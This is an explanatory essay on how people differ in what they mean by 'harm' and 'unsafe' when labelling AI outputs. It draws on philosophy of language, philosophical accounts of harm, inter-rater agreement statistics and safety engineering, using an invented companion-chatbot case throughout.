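# Do developers, evaluators and the public mean the same thing by "harm" and "unsafe" in AI risk labels, and how can it be tested?

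## What it means to share a concept and still disagree

A paid rater marks a chatbot's reply "harmful", a developer grades a new model "High" for some kind of risk, a law lists certain uses of AI as "high-risk", and a newspaper reader calls an incident unsafe. Developers train models to avoid replies that raters mark unsafe, and a high grade can delay a release. Yet people often disagree about the same reply, model or incident. They may expect different consequences, or they may mean different things by the word. Better evidence about consequences can resolve the first kind of disagreement, but two people who use "harm" for different things can still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

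An invented case shows how many different disagreements can produce the same split between raters. A man whose wife died six weeks ago writes late at night to a companion chatbot, an AI product sold as someone to talk to. He says the house is too quiet and he cannot face ringing his sister again. The chatbot replies that he need not ring anyone tonight, that he can write at any hour, and that he might like to talk about his wife. Four raters must mark the reply "safe" or "unsafe".

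Ruth marks the reply unsafe because she expects the man to come back every night and let his sister and friends drift away. Omar marks it safe because he expects it only to comfort the man through a bad night. Lena expects the same thing as Ruth but marks the reply safe because she does not count that sort of dependence as harm. She would point out that people also lean on dogs and the radio. Piotr expects dependence and counts it as harm, but he marks the reply safe because he thinks the harm is too slight to call the reply "unsafe".

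Three of the four people gave the same answer, but each disagrees with Ruth for a different reason. Omar has a different causal belief about what the reply will lead to. Piotr has a different threshold for how bad or how likely something must be before he applies the label. Lena seems to have a different idea of what harm is. People can also disagree because one of them misread the task. If Omar had thought he was judging the man's message instead of the chatbot's reply, his "safe" would have answered a different question, and rereading the instructions would resolve the disagreement.

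People's values also differ on whose interests count. The sister in this story loses phone calls she would have liked to get. A rater who takes her into account might mark the reply unsafe even if it only benefits the man, while Omar might hold that the company is responsible only to its user. Values and concepts are hard to separate here. We could say that the rater has a wider concept of harm than Omar, one that includes a loss to anyone, or that she shares his concept but has a stricter view of what companies owe to outsiders. Everything she has done so far fits both descriptions.

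A *label* is the word or grade that someone attaches to an output, a model or an incident. A *written definition* is the text in a policy, taxonomy, standard or law that sets out when a label applies. A person's *concept* is what she thinks makes a word apply to something, and the word's *extension* is the set of cases to which it applies. Two different concepts can have the same extension. Putnam, in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, observes that the concept of a creature with a heart is clearly different from the concept of a creature with a kidney. Philosophers who use this example assume that every animal with one organ has the other, so the two phrases cover the same animals.

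A written definition does not by itself give people the same concept. Suppose the company's guideline says that a reply is unsafe if it is likely to cause the user serious physical, psychological or social harm. Ruth and Omar can both accept that sentence but disagree about what counts as "likely". Piotr disagrees with Ruth about what counts as "serious", and Lena disagrees with her about "social harm". All four can follow the guideline in good faith and keep the labels they gave.

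### Barring the word

*Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) calls a dispute over a sentence *verbal* when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. Its opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them, and people argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once everybody sees the two senses, there is nothing left to argue about.

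On his account, whether a dispute is verbal depends on the people in it and what they already agree about, so two raters who disagree about whether a reply is unsafe may be having a verbal dispute, while another two may disagree about the facts. He also holds that applying a word to different things does not show that people mean different things by it. People who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer apply "murderer" to different people, but nobody concludes that they mean different things by the word.

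Asking people to define their terms is an unreliable way of finding verbal disputes, since most of us define our own words badly. Chalmers proposes a "method of elimination" instead:

1. Bar the disputed word, along with its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary over which the parties still disagree, and which is part of what they were disputing. As a rough guide, it is part of the dispute if agreeing that the sentence is true would bring reasonable parties to one verdict on the original question, and agreeing that it is false would bring them to the other.
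3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is not wholly verbal. If there is none, it is, apart from one exception.

Ruth and Omar's dispute is clearly about the world. Without using the words "unsafe", "harmful" or "dangerous", they can still disagree about whether the man will be ringing his sister less often in three months' time. Omar would change his label if he came to believe that the man would ring her less. A study that followed bereaved users could in principle settle the dispute.

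Piotr's case is less straightforward. Suppose he and Ruth agree that the effect is two fewer calls a month. Chalmers treats a dispute over whether someone is tall as verbal when both sides agree on the person's height, and by that standard Ruth and Piotr's dispute about "unsafe" is verbal. But we can also ask them what the company should do. If Ruth wants such replies trained out of the model and Piotr thinks that would leave too many lonely people worse off, they have a disagreement they can state without the barred words. If both would leave the reply as it is, or both would have the chatbot suggest ringing the sister tomorrow, they were only disagreeing about where "unsafe" begins.

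For Lena we can use a variant of the method that Chalmers calls the subscript gambit, which gives each side's account of the word its own name. Let harm₁ be any lasting loss to a person's life, whether or not the person minds it, and let harm₂ be injury or felt distress. Ruth and Lena agree that the reply leads to harm₁ and not to harm₂. Lena may also agree with Ruth about how much trouble companies should take to avoid harm₁ and merely prefer to call it something else, in which case perhaps nothing still divides them. But if she holds that adults may spend their evenings as they like and that a company has no business protecting them from harm₁, she and Ruth disagree about what the company ought to do, whatever words they use.

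If Ruth and Lena cannot use "ought", "should" or any other moral word, they have no way to state what divides them. The third step would then class their dispute as verbal, which seems wrong. Chalmers explains this exception by proposing that some concepts are so basic that no plainer terms exist in which to restate a disagreement about them, and he suggests that the moral "ought" is one. He calls these bedrock concepts and offers the idea as a working hypothesis, admitting that he has no conclusive argument against someone who denies that any concepts are more basic than others. For "harm" the difficulty is practical. The word both describes an effect and condemns it, so barring it tends to push a dispute towards "ought", where a difference in concept is very hard to tell from a difference in values.

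Real disputes will often be partly verbal, with people differing over the word as well as over facts or values. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* cautions that calling a philosophical debate merely verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, because philosophers tend to choose their words with care. Raters working through a queue of replies with only two buttons can't choose their words, so it is easier to justify suspecting a verbal dispute among them, but confirming it still requires questioning them.

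### Sharing a concept while being wrong about it

In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave reasons to hesitate before concluding that Ruth and Lena have different concepts, even if they go on applying "harm" to different things.

Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech. In a passage set out in Louis deRosset's lecture notes, he says that his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech, yet his word "elm" applies to elms and his word "beech" to beeches. His own understanding therefore doesn't determine which tree each word applies to. *Meaning and Reference* (Putnam 1973) explains this by a division of linguistic labour, in which only some speakers know the criteria for certain words and everyone else relies on cooperation with them. A manager who repeats that a model has reached a developer's "High" grade, without knowing which tests lie behind it, relies in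 the same way on people who do know.

Burge's example is closer to Lena's position. His *Individualism and the Mental* describes a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiffening joints are a symptom of it. He also fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient gives way at once and, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Foundations of Mind*, asks what else might be wrong with his leg. He thinks he was mistaken about the same thing the doctor was talking about, not that he was using "arthritis" in a sense of his own, and he could only have been mistaken in this way if they shared a concept. *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of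 Mind and Language*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls the resulting view social externalism, the view that the contents of our beliefs depend essentially on the norms of our social surroundings. Not everyone accepts it. One can insist that the patient had a private concept of arthritis all along, and that what he said about his thigh was true.

The argument suggests showing Lena a written definition that lists emotional dependence among the harms. If she replies that she had not realised it counted, and changes her label, then like the patient she shared the concept but had a false belief about it. If she replies that the definition is wrong, her case differs from his. The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because the patient already accepted his doctor's authority over "arthritis", and it is not obvious who has that authority over "harm". The company's policy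 staff, a grief counsellor and the widower all have some claim to it. A rater may also change her label only because the company pays her to follow its guideline, without changing her mind.

Burge's view requires a distinction between the public concept that a word expresses and each speaker's own grasp of it. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, calls this private grasp a "concept representation" and notes that it may be partial or mistaken and still shape what a person infers and does. Citing earlier research, he adds that people are largely unaware of how much these private understandings vary. Labels are evidence of each labeller's private grasp. If Ruth and Lena have all the facts and still disagree, they probably differ in what they take harm to be. Whether they also express different public concepts depends on whether either of them would accept correction,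 and from whom.

### Arguing about what a word ought to mean

Burge's patient shows that people can use a word differently and still share a concept. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) argue that people can also mean different things by a word and still really disagree, because they are arguing, usually without saying so, about how the word should be used. They call this metalinguistic negotiation. Their account opposes a common philosophical argument that if two people really disagree about whether something is good, they must mean the same thing by "good", since otherwise they would be talking past each other.

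In their paper, two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chili. He says that it is spicy and she says that it is not. They agree on how it tastes, and the kitchen probably has no settled standard of spiciness that either could be wrong about. They argue because cooks stop adding spice once they have agreed to call a dish spicy. Ruth and Piotr are in much the same position if a company withholds whatever its raters call unsafe, because their disagreement about the threshold for "unsafe" is then about which replies people will get to read.

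People can negotiate what a word means as well as where its threshold lies. Plunkett and Sundell borrow a sports-radio argument over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the century's greatest athletes. Everyone knew his races and his speed, but one side regularly applied "athlete" to animals and the other never did. Each side was in effect recommending its own usage, probably because they disagreed about who deserves that kind of praise. In their higher-stakes example, the word is "torture". The United Nations counts any infliction of severe physical or mental suffering to punish or to extract information, so someone who follows its definition will call waterboarding torture. Someone who follows a former US Justice Department definition, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent loss of a significant bodily function, may deny it. Each can be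 right by the definition they have adopted and still have good reason to argue about which definition should govern the treatment of prisoners. On this reading, Ruth and Lena are recommending rival meanings of "harm" to the company that employs them.

This differs from a disagreement about what the standard already is. If Ruth and Piotr disagree about how much dependence the guideline requires for "unsafe", and the guideline gives a figure, one of them is mistaken and they can look it up. Looking it up won't settle a disagreement about what the figure should be.

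Chalmers would describe the same dispute differently from Plunkett and Sundell, but their views are closer than they seem. Chalmers sets aside any remaining disagreement that bears on the original sentence only through a claim about the word, so he would class a pure negotiation over "unsafe" as verbal. But he also says that verbal disputes can matter a great deal when a word carries approval or condemnation, and he too uses "torture" as an example. Under both accounts, the practical step is to ask the parties what they think should follow from the label.

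Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. The chatbot case gives her some support. If the company replaced "unsafe" with two labels, "fosters dependence" and "causes distress", Ruth and Lena would agree on every label but could still disagree about whether to withhold the reply. This suggests that their dispute was about more than the word. Plunkett and Sundell can accept this, since they distinguish the immediate topic of an argument from the views that led people to start it. Their central claim is more modest and survives the objection. They later argue, in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, that nobody has to prove the analysis conclusively to block the inference from real disagreement to shared meaning. So a heated argument about AI harm is poor evidence that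 the two sides have the same thing in mind.

### What agreement statistics measure

Projects that collect labels usually report how far their raters agreed. *Inter-rater reliability* is the degree to which raters give the same cases the same labels, corrected for chance. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which bears the name of the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

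Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the cases at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means that raters agreed less often than expected by chance.

Suppose two raters label ten replies. They agree that four are unsafe and four are safe, and they disagree on the other two, so Dₒ is 2/10, or 0.20. Dₑ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all twenty, ten "unsafe" and ten "safe", differ. That is 2 × (10/20) × (10/19), or about 0.53. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.53, or roughly 0.62.

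Now suppose they agree that eight replies are safe and again split on two. They still agree on eight out of ten, but the pool now holds only two "unsafe" labels against eighteen "safe" ones, so Dₑ falls to about 0.19 and alpha to about −0.06. When almost everything is safe, agreeing that replies are safe raises alpha very little. Comparisons of alpha between datasets therefore have to allow for how rare the unsafe cases were.

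Two raters can have a perfect alpha and still mean different things by "unsafe". Suppose they label ten replies to bereaved users. Five of the replies assure the user that the dead person can hear him and urge him to come back every night, and the other five do neither. One rater calls a reply unsafe if it deceives, the other if it fosters dependence. Their labels match on all ten, so alpha is 1, but they will disagree on the first honest reply that fosters dependence. Chalmers calls their earlier match "verbal agreement", and it could last a long time in a dataset where the bad features tend to occur together.

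Conversely, two raters can share a concept and still get a low alpha because their thresholds differ. If both rank ten replies in the same order from worst to best, but one draws the line after the three worst and the other after the seven worst, they disagree on four replies and alpha is 0.24.

Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena each label ten replies like the one to the widower. Ruth marks five unsafe because she expects them to cause dependence. Omar expects only comfort and marks all ten safe. Lena expects dependence from the same five but also marks all ten safe, because she does not count dependence as harm. Omar's and Lena's labels are identical, so alpha with Ruth is about −0.27 for both, although Omar shares Ruth's concept of harm and Lena does not. To distinguish the two disagreements, a researcher has to tell the raters what happened and ask them to label the replies again. If they learned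 that the five users did stop ringing their families, Omar would change his labels and Lena would keep hers.

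## What counts as harm

Since the 1980s, moral philosophers have tried to define exactly what harm is, and so what Ruth and Lena could be disagreeing about. They test each proposed definition with short, odd cases, many of which feature Batman by convention, and look for one in which the definition gives an answer that few people would accept.

### Worse off than otherwise

Most of the debate is about the counterfactual comparative account. As Johansson and Risberg state it in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, an event harms a person if she would have been better off had the event not occurred. She doesn't have to feel pain, or even notice. If the widower loses his calls with his sister because of the chatbot's reply, and he would have had a better life without that reply, then on this account it harms him however content he is. Ruth seems to have a similar view of harm. The account also explains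 why killing someone painlessly harms them, since they lose the life they would have had.

The best-known difficulty for the counterfactual account is preemption, where one bad event prevents another. Hanna's *Harm* (2015) discusses Ben Bradley's example, in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. He would have died even without the heart attack, so the account implies that it did him no harm, which Bradley and many others find absurd.

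Hanna replies by distinguishing *pro tanto* harm from overall harm. An event is pro tanto harmful if something about it is bad for the person, and overall harmful if the bad outweighs the good. Invasive surgery that saves a life is pro tanto harmful but overall beneficial. The heart attack is pro tanto harmful because it hurts and belongs to a group of events that together cost Batman his future. It is not overall harmful unless the cannonball would have hurt less. That seems reasonable, since a man who knew he was about to die either way would have little reason to care which one killed him.

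The distinction helps less when the alternative is something worse that the same person would have done. Alastair Norcross imagined the basketball coach Bobby Knight choking a philosopher, Phil. Knight would have dismembered Phil if he had not been using his anger-management techniques, so on the simple account the choking benefits Phil. Hanna therefore compares a free act with what would have happened had the agent not acted on his fundamental intention, which in Knight's case was to hurt Phil. In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman responds with a version of the case in which Knight also believes that hitting people with a baseball bat improves their character. If this Knight had not meant to hurt Phil, he would have tried to help him, with worse results, so the choking is harmless on Hanna's account too. Immerman proposes instead that you harm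 someone if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing. On this account Knight harms Phil, as expected, but the baseline is awkward for complaints about a failure to act, and Immerman treats those cases separately.

The other standing objection is that the account confuses harming people with failing to benefit them. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off had Batman not changed his mind, so on this account the change of mind harms him. Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit him. Hanna imagines that the Joker talked Batman out of the gift. If the Joker harmed Robin, he did so only through Batman's change of mind, so the change of mind must have harmed Robin too, though only a little. Hanna suspects that we resist this conclusion because we more readily call an act harmful when we think it wrong, and Batman was entitled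 to keep his clubs.

Klocksiem (2012) replies in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* that claims about what would have happened depend on context. If Batman was never likely to go through with giving Robin the clubs, the nearest alternative may be one in which Robin doesn't get them anyway. In a case of Immerman's, someone cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which she would have enjoyed more. The simple account implies that the kind words harmed her, and neither reply deals easily with this case.

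### Worse off than before

On the historical or temporal account, an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than before. As expected, this implies that Robin is not harmed in the golf clubs case, because he loses nothing he had, and that Phil is harmed, because he was breathing comfortably until Knight seized him. It also implies that the companion chatbot does not harm the widower if, six weeks after his wife's death, he is no lonelier than when he first wrote to it.

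Johansson and Risberg describe a boy who is recovering from a long illness when his mother, who does not want him to get well, gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms permanent. He ends up exactly as well off as he was before the drug, so on the temporal account she has not harmed him. A defender could reply that she wronged him by taking away his recovery, and that we say "harm" because we condemn her. But it would be strange to say that a patient was not harmed when a thief stole his medicine on its way to the hospital. *Harm as negative prudential value*, which defends a rival account, lists that theft among the problems for the temporal account, along with conditions present from birth, where there is no better earlier state to compare with.

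### Bad states and unwanted states

On the causal account, an event harms a person by causing them to be in a bad state. If "bad" means bad in itself, as pain is, then killing someone painlessly does not normally harm them. Many defenders of the account therefore count a state as bad if the person would have been better off not being in it.

Johansson and Risberg object to this version with an example in which a hundred of Batman's fans each have a pill that would cure him of a disease, but only one may give him a pill. The last fan's pill also tastes of strawberries and would leave him slightly better off than the others would. The first fan gives him hers, and he is now moderately well off. They argue that if he were not in exactly that state, he would have had the strawberry pill and been better off, so this version implies that the first fan harmed him by curing him. A defender can reply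 that if he were not moderately well off, the most likely reason would be that the first pill had failed. Johansson and Risberg answer that we can add details to the story that make the strawberry pill the nearest alternative.

They also doubt that something has to cause a bad state in order to harm someone. Suppose that certain nerve activity makes up Batman's pain without causing it, as tiles make up a mosaic. The nerve activity still harms him. One can widen the account to "causes or makes up a bad state", but they say we then need to know what causing and making up have in common.

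Seana Shiffrin defends a *non-comparative* account of harm, which looks only at the state a person is in. Rabenberg's *Harm* (2015) reports that she takes harm to be a condition that clashes severely with the person's will. The widower wants to write every night, so if Lena shares Shiffrin's view, she will not count his dependence as harm. Rabenberg objects that a person is harmed if somebody breaks her arm while she is unconscious, even if it is mended before she wakes. Shiffrin could reply that the person would have objected had she been awake. Rabenberg then imagines a man so depressed that he wants nothing, even dispositionally, and who is still harmed by a broken arm. A person's will can also be thwarted without harm, as when a parent orders a child out of the mud.

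Elizabeth Harman leaves out the will and speaks only of bad states, such as pain and bodily damage. Rabenberg objects that a genius reduced to average intelligence by a brain injury has been harmed but is not in a bad state. He also imagines a magician who replaces a patient's lost arm with a mediocre one that aches, yet has surely not harmed her. Harman answers such cases by saying that a benefactor doesn't cause the bad state but only prevents a worse one. This works well for a doctor who relieves half of a patient's pain, but badly for the magician, because he gave the patient the arm that aches.

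*Harm as negative prudential value* revives the approach by defining harm as what is bad for someone from her own point of view. This definition covers mice, which plainly try to avoid being eaten, as well as people. It also covers a vegan who enjoys a meal without knowing that it contains animal products. The depressed man may still be a problem for this definition if nothing at all matters to him.

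Johansson and Risberg themselves propose that an event harms a person if it adversely affects her well-being. They don't define "adversely affects" because they think we already understand it well enough. A stock-market crash adversely affects the economy even if another crash would have followed. In the same way, Knight harms Phil, whereas the first fan's pill plainly does Batman good. The vegan's meal is perhaps the best counterexample, if it harms her without affecting her well-being. Johansson and Risberg could reply that anyone who thinks the meal harms her should also think it adversely affects her well-being, because on some theories getting what we don't want is bad for us in itself.

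The more obvious complaint is that the definition tells us little. Its defenders concede that it may be less illuminating than its rivals, but they count it a merit that the definition leaves unclear cases unclear. Philosophers who have studied the golf clubs example for years still disagree about it. This is a drawback for anyone comparing raters, because Ruth and Lena could both accept the definition and learn nothing about why their labels differ.

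Bradley drew a harsher conclusion from the same counterexamples. He called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and recommended that moral theorists replace it with better-defined concepts, as chemists abandoned phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things. If he is right, a single speaker may use "harm" in one way about a death and in another about a missed gift. His remedy resembles Chalmers's practice of barring a disputed word, but raters still have to press a button marked "harmful", and dropping the word from moral theory does not show what they mean by it.

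### A definition with a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think that the debate stalled because philosophers spoke of causes without defining them. Their definition starts from a causal model, which is a list of variables with equations stating how each depends on the others. One variable, O, is the outcome. A utility function u rates each outcome for the person concerned from 0 to 1, and a *default utility* d sets the level against which to judge it. An action x that leads to outcome o harms the person if two conditions hold:

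- H1: u(o) < d. The outcome is worse than the default.
- H2: there is an alternative action x′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than some better outcome o′.

The harm is *strict* if a further condition holds:

- H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have happened under x′.

To check whether x caused o rather than o′, we replace x with x′ in the model, and we may hold other variables at their actual values. This solves the problem of the cannonball. It did not actually kill Batman, so if we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives.

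The paper's main example is a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead on a motorway. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, but the collision is eight seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob is injured. The outcome O is 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car, and the utility of each outcome equals its number. The default is that Bob is unhurt, so d = 1. H1 holds because 0.5 < 1. H2 compares steering into the fence with doing nothing, while holding fixed the fact that the car did not hit the stationary car. Bob would then be unhurt, so steering into the fence caused an outcome of 0.5 rather than 1, and the car harmed him. H3 considers what would actually have happened if the car had done nothing. It would have hit the stationary car, and the outcome would have been 0. Since 0.5 is greater than 0, H3 does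 not hold, so the harm is not strict and the manufacturer can argue that it was justified.

Bob says that the car should have alerted him, because he would have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. He is adding a third action to the model, and the harm is strict compared with that action. He and the manufacturer can accept the same definition of harm and still disagree about which options the car had and how well Bob drives.

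People can also share the definition and disagree about the default. Beckers and colleagues consider a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States a waiter can expect a tip, so the default is an income that includes it, and the diner harms him. In much of Europe the default doesn't include a tip, so the diner doesn't harm him. Beckers and colleagues give no method for choosing the default and regard that freedom as a strength. Johansson and Risberg worry about accounts on which harm varies with context. They hold that an act is either wrong or not, and that it is hard to see how harm could bear on whether it is wrong if the same act is harmful in one conversation and harmless in another.

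Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put the default elsewhere. They compare what a person got with what she would have got from a default *action*, and count only the shortfall:

harm = the expected value of max{0, U(default action) − U(actual action)}

Two treatments can have the same survival rate but different expected harm. Suppose a disease kills half of the people who have it. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Under either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. But half of the patients the second treatment kills would have survived without it. Measured against no treatment, its expected harm is therefore 0.1 deaths per patient, while the first treatment's is zero.

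The default action also differs between a doctor and a passer-by. If guidelines require a doctor to treat a patient, treatment is the default, and she harms the patient by withholding it. A passer-by has no duty of care, so the default is not to treat, and by doing nothing he only fails to benefit the patient.

Richens and colleagues think that the rival definition counts too many acts as harm. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning within range of two enemy marksmen. The first will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the second marksman fires. H2 lets us hold fixed the fact that the first marksman did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so under H2 the officer harmed the soldier. But nothing the officer did could have saved the soldier. Holding facts fixed therefore seems to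 give the wrong answer here, although it gives the right one about the cannonball.

### Five cases for telling the concepts apart

Once raters know the consequences of a reply, cases on which the accounts disagree can show which concept of harm each rater holds. Here are five:

1. A chatbot tells a man which cleaning products give off poisonous fumes when mixed. He uses them against a neighbour, who falls ill. He would have found the same facts within a minute by searching the web.
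2. A woman asks for help with a letter and mentions two medicines that are dangerous together. The chatbot improves the letter and says nothing about the medicines. She takes both and ends up in hospital.
3. A man asks why nobody answers his job applications. The chatbot finds the mistake, and he soon has a job, but it also jeers at his spelling and he feels ashamed for a week.
4. A chatbot gives a mother a dangerously high dose for her child's medicine. She forgets the figure and follows the bottle, and never learns of the mistake.
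5. A chatbot writes a joke that presents Roma people as thieves. The man who asked for it laughs and deletes it. No Roma person hears it, and he treats nobody differently afterwards.

The verdicts below are inferences from the definitions. The causal column uses the version of the causal account that defines a bad state as one that is bad in itself. The will-based column uses Shiffrin's account and treats harming as causing the unwanted state.

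| Case | Counterfactual | Temporal | Causal | Will-based | Negative influence on well-being | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information available elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the default is good health |
| Failure to warn | Only if an omission counts as an event | No: the medicines made her worse off | Only if omissions can be causes | Only if omissions can be causes | Unclear | Yes, if the default is good health |
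| Helpful but humiliating | Not overall | Not overall | Yes | Yes | Not overall | Only if the default is a civil answer that helps as much |
| Risk that never materialises | No | No | No | Only if she objects to the risk itself | No | No |
| Stereotype its targets never hear | Only if being demeaned is bad in itself | Only if being demeaned is bad in itself | No, if the joke makes up the bad state and does not cause it | Yes, if they object to anyone demeaning them | Only if being demeaned is bad in itself | Only if being demeaned lowers utility |

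The poisoned neighbour case is the best test of whether raters use a counterfactual concept of harm, but a single "no" proves little, because a rater may simply blame the man and not the chatbot. Showing a second group the same story without the web search would tell us more. If people find harm when the chatbot was the only source but not when the facts could be found in a minute, they are probably comparing what happened with what would have happened without the chatbot.

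The failure to warn also needs a second version in which the company sells the chatbot as an adviser on medicines. Someone who finds harm only in that version is judging by what the woman could expect, as with the doctor and the passer-by. For the jeering reply, the same person could answer yes to "Did it harm him in any way?" and no to "Did it harm him overall?" Raters given only the label "harmful" have to guess which question they are answering.

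Someone who calls the wrong dose harmful, knowing that it harmed nobody, is probably using "harmful" to mean "tending to cause harm", as we do when we say that smoking is harmful. Richens and colleagues can express this sense too, because the reply's expected harm was above zero when the chatbot gave it. This forward-looking sense is close to "unsafe", and it may be the only one that raters can use when they have only the text of a reply.

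The joke tests beliefs about well-being at least as much as beliefs about harm, so it is limited evidence for choosing between accounts. Lena's response to it could still help show what she means by harm. If she thinks harm requires injury or felt distress, she will find none. If she thinks harm is whatever goes against a person's will, she may well find some, since few Roma people would want such a joke written about them, even in private. The widower's case could not separate these two concepts, because he was neither distressed nor unwilling.

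### What ordinary speakers do

None of this shows that ordinary speakers disagree about harm. Philosophers on every side think that Knight harmed Phil, and they reject definitions that don't count this as harm. Their theories differ partly because they are trying to fit one formula to largely shared verdicts. People who can't define "harm" might still agree about nearly every case. But philosophers' verdicts may be unusual, and Rabenberg warns that his intuitions are only his own. Surveys are needed to find out whether ordinary speakers agree, and the experiments done so far mostly concern the step from harm to wrongdoing.

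In 2022 Royzman and Borislow published studies of what they called wrongless harms. In one story a boxer hits his opponent to win a contest, and in another a woman leaves her boyfriend to have more time for her career. Participants agreed that both characters had put their own interests first, but denied that either had done anything morally wrong. Royzman and Borislow concluded that such judgments are too unpredictable and dependent on context to follow any single template.

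Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, reply that these studies did not measure perceived injustice. On the model that Sousa developed with Jared Piazza and others, people judge a harmful act wrong when they see it as unjust. Kürthy and Sousa gave each of 301 American participants two of six stories and asked whether the act was wrong and whether it was unjust or unfair. The two answers were positively correlated in every story, with coefficients from 0.42 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But most participants saw no injustice in any of the stories, and a correlation could not show which judgment led to the other.

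For the second study, they wrote a just and an unjust version of four stories and showed each of 888 people one version of one story. In one story, an employer does not renew two employees' contracts. In the just version, his start-up needs the money and the two are his least experienced staff. In the unjust version, the firm is already thriving, the two have worked exceptionally hard for it, and he gains only a little. For every story, more people judged the act wrong in the unjust version, but the effect was far smaller for the employer story (0.29 on the same scale) than for one about a boxer (0.84). In the unjust versions of two stories, the boxer throws an illegal punch and a chess player tricks a novice, so participants may have been reacting to cheating in particular.

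These results count against the claim that there is no pattern. They are weaker evidence about how people use the word "harm", because in the second study the researchers asked participants whether the person could foresee the effect on the other, such as the employees' distress, and the researchers themselves described that effect as harm. About 97 per cent said yes, including many who saw nothing wrong in the act, so people readily separate causing someone distress from wronging them. Their answers don't show whether they would say that the employer *harmed* his staff. If Hanna is right that we tend to moralise harm, they would say so more often in the unjust version. A researcher who wants to know what people mean when they label a reply "harmful" should therefore ask them separately whether it was unfair.

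Kürthy and Sousa also found signs that "selfish" has more than one ordinary meaning. In 591 of the 602 responses to their first study, participants agreed that the person had put their own interests first. When asked whether they meant that the person was being selfish, 268 said yes and 323 said no. Of those who said no, 96 per cent had seen no injustice. Kürthy and Sousa infer that some speakers use "selfish" to mean putting yourself first, while others use it to mean doing so unfairly, though they acknowledge that other explanations fit. "Harm" could be ambiguous in the same way, and a similar follow-up question would be an easy way to check.

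People's use of harm-related words may also depend on when they learned them. In a 2016 article, *Concept Creep*, the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychology had widened its concepts of abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice over several decades. He said concepts spread "horizontally" to new kinds of case, as when researchers extended "bullying" from schoolchildren to adults at work, and "vertically" to milder cases. His evidence came mainly from definitions and research in psychology, so it doesn't establish that the public's concept of harm has widened. The two directions need different tests, though. If younger raters mark more chatbot replies harmful than older raters do, they may be counting new kinds of effect, such as dependence, or milder cases of the same kinds. Lena differs from Ruth in the first way, and Piotr differs from Ruth in the second.

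## What "unsafe" means in research, engineering and developers' labels

Safety engineers call a car or a medicine safe when its risk of harm is acceptable, even though it can still hurt people. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, applies this standard to AI and defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", where risk is the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. He adds that risk is not an objective quantity, because it depends on things that are hard to measure, such as how people will really use a tool. Whether a risk is unacceptable depends on who bears it and what else is at stake, so he wants the people affected, or their representatives, to take part in the decision. Developers can rarely be certain that a system is free from unacceptable risk, but they can support that claim with a *safety case*, a structured argument that lays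 out the evidence and assumptions for others to examine.

Safety engineers traditionally counted physical injury as harm, then damage to property, and more recently damage to psychological well-being and the environment. Habli would have AI safety also cover discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions. He argues that progress will be slow until people share an understanding of AI safety. But, as with the company's guideline, all four raters of the reply to the widower could accept his definition without changing their labels.

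Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that an AI system isn't safe just because it does what its makers intend. In system safety engineering, a requirement states what a system should do, while a safety requirement limits the harm it may cause in doing it. Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn. Under its safety requirement, the car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Without that limit, the car could reach the correct lane every time by pulling in sharply in front of other drivers.

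She thinks AI researchers lose this distinction when they equate safety with *alignment*, which means designing systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values. A companion chatbot designed to keep lonely people company may succeed while the widower's friends drift away. Alignment researchers can reply that human values include friendship, so a chatbot that isolates people was never aligned. Khlaaf answers that even well-intentioned designs produce harms nobody foresaw, and someone has to look for them. That is a good reason to assess risks separately, but a weaker reason to deny, as she also does, that alignment is part of safety.

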